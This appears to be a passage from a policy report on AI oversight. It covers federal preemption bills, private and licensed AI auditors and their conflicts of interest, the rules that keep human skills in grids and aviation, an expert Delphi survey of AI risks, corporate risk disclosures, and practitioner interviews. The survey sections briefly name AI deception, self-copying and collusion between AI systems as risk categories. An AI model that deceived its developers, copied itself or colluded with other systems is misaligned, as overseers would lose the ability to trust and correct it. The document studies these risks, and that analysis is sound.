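The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could have stopped other states from copying Illinois. States would still have been free to regulate organisations that use AI.

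In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan released an outline that would make the federal law a minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

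State governors want a similar division of work, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. They ask the federal government to handle national and international risks while states govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee. Those areas include many critical systems, so states would keep the power that matters most for delegation, which most of them have barely used. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that two of three speakers at a December debate did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, while the third expected some movement.

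### Regulators that compete for clients

Governments may lack the expertise to judge AI systems, and laws change slowly. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose to hire that expertise through a market. Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Their plan works as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
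2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve that outcome.
3. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of supervising their clients.
5. The government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

For a grid company, the required outcome could be that its engineers regain manual control within 30 minutes in an unannounced drill. One private regulator might achieve this with simulators and another by rotating staff through a control room without AI, and the government would not need to know in advance which worked better. This outcome would also protect reversibility directly, which accident rates and insurance premiums do not. But the protection depends on which outcome the government chooses. If it measured only the number of blackouts, a private regulator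 could meet the target by approving full automation.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by AI policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes that government authorise and supervise private bodies that certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection gives companies a reason to join, but it also removes some of the pressure that liability puts on them. The exchange makes the public safer only if the private bodies prevent more harm than the threat of those lawsuits would have.

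California considered a version of this exchange. An early draft of SB 813 gave certified developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care, according to LegiPlex. The governor signed the final law on 9 September 2026 without that presumption. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but no company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law creates the licence but leaves out Hadfield and Clark's requirement that companies use licensed auditors and Ball's full reward for those that do. Demand may therefore depend on whether insurers, customers or other states ask for the audits.

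### Choosing the easiest auditor

A developer that picks its own auditor may pick a lenient one. Suppose a strict auditor would make the developer delay a model for a month, which would cost it $500 million, while a lenient one would approve the model at once. If the government later exposed the lenient audit, the developer would lose $5 billion in sales and legal protection. The strict auditor is the better financial choice for the developer only if the chance of exposure is above 10 percent.

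Auditors have a similar problem because very few companies train frontier models. An auditor with four clients that pay equal fees loses a quarter of its income when one leaves.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. In a field experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as legal when it broke the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

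Illinois has adopted only part of this remedy. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer from tying payment to the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it, and can hire another one the next year. Keith reports that Utah legislators are considering how to deal with the same conflict of interest.

From 2029, California's AB 1405 will ban unregistered people from selling or carrying out audits for compliance with state AI law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law, according to its summary, bans them from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are taking part in the audit, and generally bans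 interests that would impair their independence. An auditor may therefore go easy on a developer they hope to work for after the audit.

Licensing private regulators can also give companies a reason to avoid weak ones. Under Ball's approach, a developer that chose a careless regulator to certify it could lose its legal protection if the government withdrew that regulator's licence. This deters companies only if they believe the government would act, and a government might hesitate to close a private regulator that supervised half the industry.

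How governments pay private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market with the evolutionary methods that Han and colleagues applied to AI races. In the model, rewarding regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour worked badly because companies adjusted to how closely they were being watched, so regulators gained little from better methods. It worked better to reward regulators unless the government discovered that they had missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

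All of these safeguards assume that someone can recognise a bad audit. In Gujarat, a second team could check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure the safety of an AI model. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce made this objection to AB 1405, calling the bill "premature" because auditors had no objective standards. The objection is strongest for questions such as whether a model would deceive its developer, and weaker for control-room drills, which are much easier to repeat.

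### Companies and the rules they face

Companies can also lobby to weaken the rules that bind them. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* links the law's weaker duties to pressure from the technology industry. Even the original $30 million fine would have equaled only about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

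Trade groups do much of this lobbying openly. In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

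The industry has lost several of these fights. Connecticut's governor signed the bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic publicly endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, while CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

A company's support for a law can be a sign that the law requires little. SB 53 largely required practices that the leading developers already followed, and New York's legislators wrote in the RAISE Act that major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks. Such laws can stop a company from quietly abandoning a practice, which has some value when competition increases, but they would not by themselves make the industry safer than its leading members already chose to be.

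Companies have a harder time shaping a congressional investigation than a bill, because a committee can demand documents and question executives. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee leaders have promised to examine AI companies, and that the party plans to examine how those companies disclose safety incidents. But committees often investigate after a scandal, and the loss of manual skills at a utility may never cause one.

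### Rules that have lasted

Strict rules have survived for decades in some industries with powerful companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a licensed operator at the controls of a working reactor at all times, and operators must pass regular tests to keep their licences. American airlines must have at least two pilots on the flight deck, although the autopilot does much of the flying. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover from trouble.

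These rules require companies to maintain human skills that they might otherwise let decline. Because the rules apply equally to competitors, an airline does not put itself at a disadvantage by training its pilots.

Aviation also shows how such rules can weaken. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress tightened the certification system in 2020, so the regulator regained some control, but only after accidents that everyone could see. Airlines, unlike a welfare agency, also have a commercial interest in strict rules, because passengers would stop flying if airliners crashed often.

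American power grids already have a rule of this kind. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made reliability standards compulsory. A private non-profit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes and enforces them under a federal regulator. It resembles one of Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators, except that it has no competitors, so a utility cannot choose a more lenient one.

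NERC's standards require grid companies to staff their control rooms with certified operators and to train them for emergencies. A company that installs an AI agent still has to employ these operators. The standards do not guarantee that they regularly run the network without the agent, but NERC could require them to practice this while they still know how. If it waited until they had retired, nobody would be doing the job, and utilities would first have to find someone who could teach it.

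## What experts say and what large companies report

NERC could require operators to practise skills before they lose them, but nobody yet measures how quickly control-room staff are losing their skills. Regulators therefore depend partly on expert judgement and on what companies report about themselves. In 2025 and 2026, researchers surveyed AI risk specialists, read large companies' public documents, and interviewed engineers who were adding AI to their organisations' software.

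### How the expert panel worked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi study*, which questions the same experts several times and shows them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The study ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. They gave ratings in the first round, which they could explain, and could revise them in the next two. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

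The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who gave the five levels 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points, in that order, was predicting a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.5.

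The experts did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", both make cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the second future short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law. Comparing the two futures therefore can't show how much of the difference would come from markets and how much from governments.

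### Racing and the loss of human agency

The study defined *competitive dynamics* as developers or states racing to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety. This risk tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49. Experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). They estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut that to about 7 percent, one of the largest falls in the study. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with high starting values have more room to fall, though the panel may also have thought that racing responds unusually well to mitigation.

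The order of the top five means little, because their averages all lay between 3.44 and 3.49.

*Loss of human agency*, the category closest to gradual disempowerment, covers people handing key decisions to AI and losing control or mental skills as a result. *Multi-agent risks* include collusion between AI systems and failures that spread from one system to another. Neither category was among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often chose as one of their top three concerns. Yet the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, even with mitigations.

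These rankings are weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the panel looked only as far as 2030 and the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could take decades. The severity scale may also suit sudden security threats better than slow social change, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Overreliance on AI, a related risk, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns, so the experts may have been worried about something the scale did not capture.

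All these percentages are opinions, and there are reasons to think they are too high. People who study AI risks may be unusually worried about them, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The panel was also not fully independent of the arguments it judged. Many of the paper's co-authors sat on it, and the co-authors include Trout, who proposed the compulsory insurance scheme, and Han, who helped develop the evolutionary models of AI races.

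### Whom the experts hold responsible

Experts also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how responsible seven groups were for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public scored 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

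The experts agreed much more often on extreme ratings than on those in the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 percent of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent chose the median itself. The experts reached consensus on 81 percent of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14 percent of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". They disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, for which the study set no consensus test. Some disagreements about responsibility also concerned values. For example, more data would not settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers' agents do to one another.

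Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a developer that slows down bears the losses alone while everyone shares the benefit. Some of the 272 experts surveyed mentioned racing in their comments, but the survey did not ask which remedies would work, so it does not show whether they oppose relying on customers, insurers or courts.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

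In *Unmitigated?*, the same core team (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) then looked for these 24 risks in documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The 539 documents included an annual report from every company, sustainability reports, and statements of AI policy. A language model classified passages about AI, and people checked its classifications for every company and risk. The team counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

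Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none (confidence interval 54 to 70 percent). Yet nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations regularly used AI.

The study has much less information about what companies do. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk, but companies rarely explained which risk a measure addressed. The people classifying these measures also often disagreed about what kind of measure each one was. Saeri and colleagues therefore published only the total, which doesn't show which risks had safeguards. Only 68 of the 100 companies acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any risk.

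The two studies use the same categories, which makes it possible to compare the experts' five most severe risks with what companies acknowledge:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% | 4% |
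| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 35% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | 16% |

Across all the risks they compared, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between severity and acknowledgement. The correlation was −0.16. With so few risks, the confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a moderate correlation in either direction is possible.

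Only four of the 200 companies acknowledged loss of human agency, and only one acknowledged multi-agent risks. All of these companies were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the 39 companies in finance and insurance mentioned either risk, although the experts considered finance one of the most vulnerable sectors.

Even the companies that acknowledged loss of human agency tended to describe it narrowly. The software company Salesforce warned that its AI might send emails that no sales manager had approved. IBM wrote that agents could affect people's ability to think critically and act independently. These worries concern single decisions or individual users rather than a whole organization's dependence on AI, such as a bank that could no longer assess loans without its agents.

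The gap is especially wide for companies that use AI in their own work or products. The experts gave these companies an average responsibility score of 4.7 out of 5 for multi-agent risks, higher than for any other risk. Of the top 100 companies, 96 use AI this way, and one of them acknowledged multi-agent risks.

### Why companies name some risks and leave out others

Companies most often acknowledged the risks of discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. A company can lose money or face a lawsuit over any of these. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report what threatens their own finances and neglect externalities, the costs that fall on others.

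The results may even overstate how much companies say about harm to society. Under "devaluation of human creativity", the examples from Disney, Apple and L'Oréal are about copyright, including whether the company can protect its own work and whether others might sue it. A Japanese trading company did show concern for artists, writing about voice actors whose voices others had copied.

Companies seem to pay more attention to a risk when their sector is more vulnerable to it. For each extra point of sector vulnerability, as rated by the experts, a company among the 100 largest was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge the risk. This gives some support to the view that self-interest makes companies careful. However, companies in sectors "extremely vulnerable" to a risk still failed to acknowledge it 77 percent of the time.

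Some of this silence has innocent explanations. Coca-Cola has little reason to discuss a race between AI developers, and other companies may manage a risk carefully without publishing anything about it. The study also excluded documents about individual AI models, where developers often discuss misalignment, and left out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded when the researchers chose their sample. Anthropic's later share filing warned investors about catastrophic risks.

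A published policy doesn't show what a company does. L'Oréal promises in its code of ethics not to rely too heavily on algorithms without human oversight, but the researchers did not check whether its managers keep that promise. A company can also understand the problem well and still sell the product. Palantir, which sells software to governments and armed forces, warned that people supervising self-driving vehicles may be unable to step in properly after long periods of inactivity. It also wrote that "self-regulation will not be enough to combat profit motives".

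Better disclosure might change how companies behave. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 percent, relative to similar European companies, after they were required to publish them. They propose that companies report a common set of AI risks, plus others specific to their sector and role, and state which measure addresses which risk. A grid company, for example, might have to publish how often its engineers run the network without the AI agent. Nearly half the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's think their customers manage AI risk adequately. Public documents currently offer little support for that view, though insurers can also ask customers for private information.

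### Human approval today, monitoring later

Interviews can reveal practices that annual reports leave out. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, conducted in March and April 2026 by research teams from Sweden, Italy and the United States. The practitioners' work covered telecommunications, defence, energy, cars, aviation, banking, insurance, government and business software. Of the two who worked in energy, one was at a renewable energy provider and the other was a consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies.

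Nearly all the interviewees described human approval as the current default. At one retail bank, company policy requires a person in the loop for every AI system. None of the financial companies in the disclosure study acknowledged the risk of losing human agency, but the bank's policy suggests that a company can keep people involved without discussing that risk in public.

Many interviewees expected people to move from approving each decision to watching the system and stepping in when something looked wrong. The underwater-vehicle consultant supported human approval at the start, but thought companies could "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. A long run of good decisions would build that confidence by showing that the system works, but it would not show that engineers could still manage without the system.

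He had also seen a company's engineers extend the autonomy of a $5 million underwater vehicle too early, without first repeating the controlled tests that were supposed to show whether they needed a kill switch. During a later test, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and an automatic kill switch stopped it.

Several interviewees worried about losing the skills that supervision requires. One said that AI makes senior engineers much more productive but makes junior engineers less effective, because they don't understand the system well enough to judge the AI's output. The interviewee from the bank saw employees handing their thinking to AI and losing the ability to evaluate what it produced. This matches the Missing Junior Loop in Catalini and colleagues' model. The loss of skills also makes the expected move to monitoring riskier, because of Bainbridge's irony of automation.

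Bosch and colleagues chose people who were directly involved in adopting AI or building it into products, partly through their own contacts. These people know how their organisations work, but may also be more favourable to AI than their colleagues. A sample of eighteen people can't show how common any practice is, and most of them talked about software development, so their answers are weak evidence about who is allowed to open a switch on a power grid.

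On defence, an interviewee who works on surveillance systems said that national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do. He expected that rule to change quickly in an active conflict.
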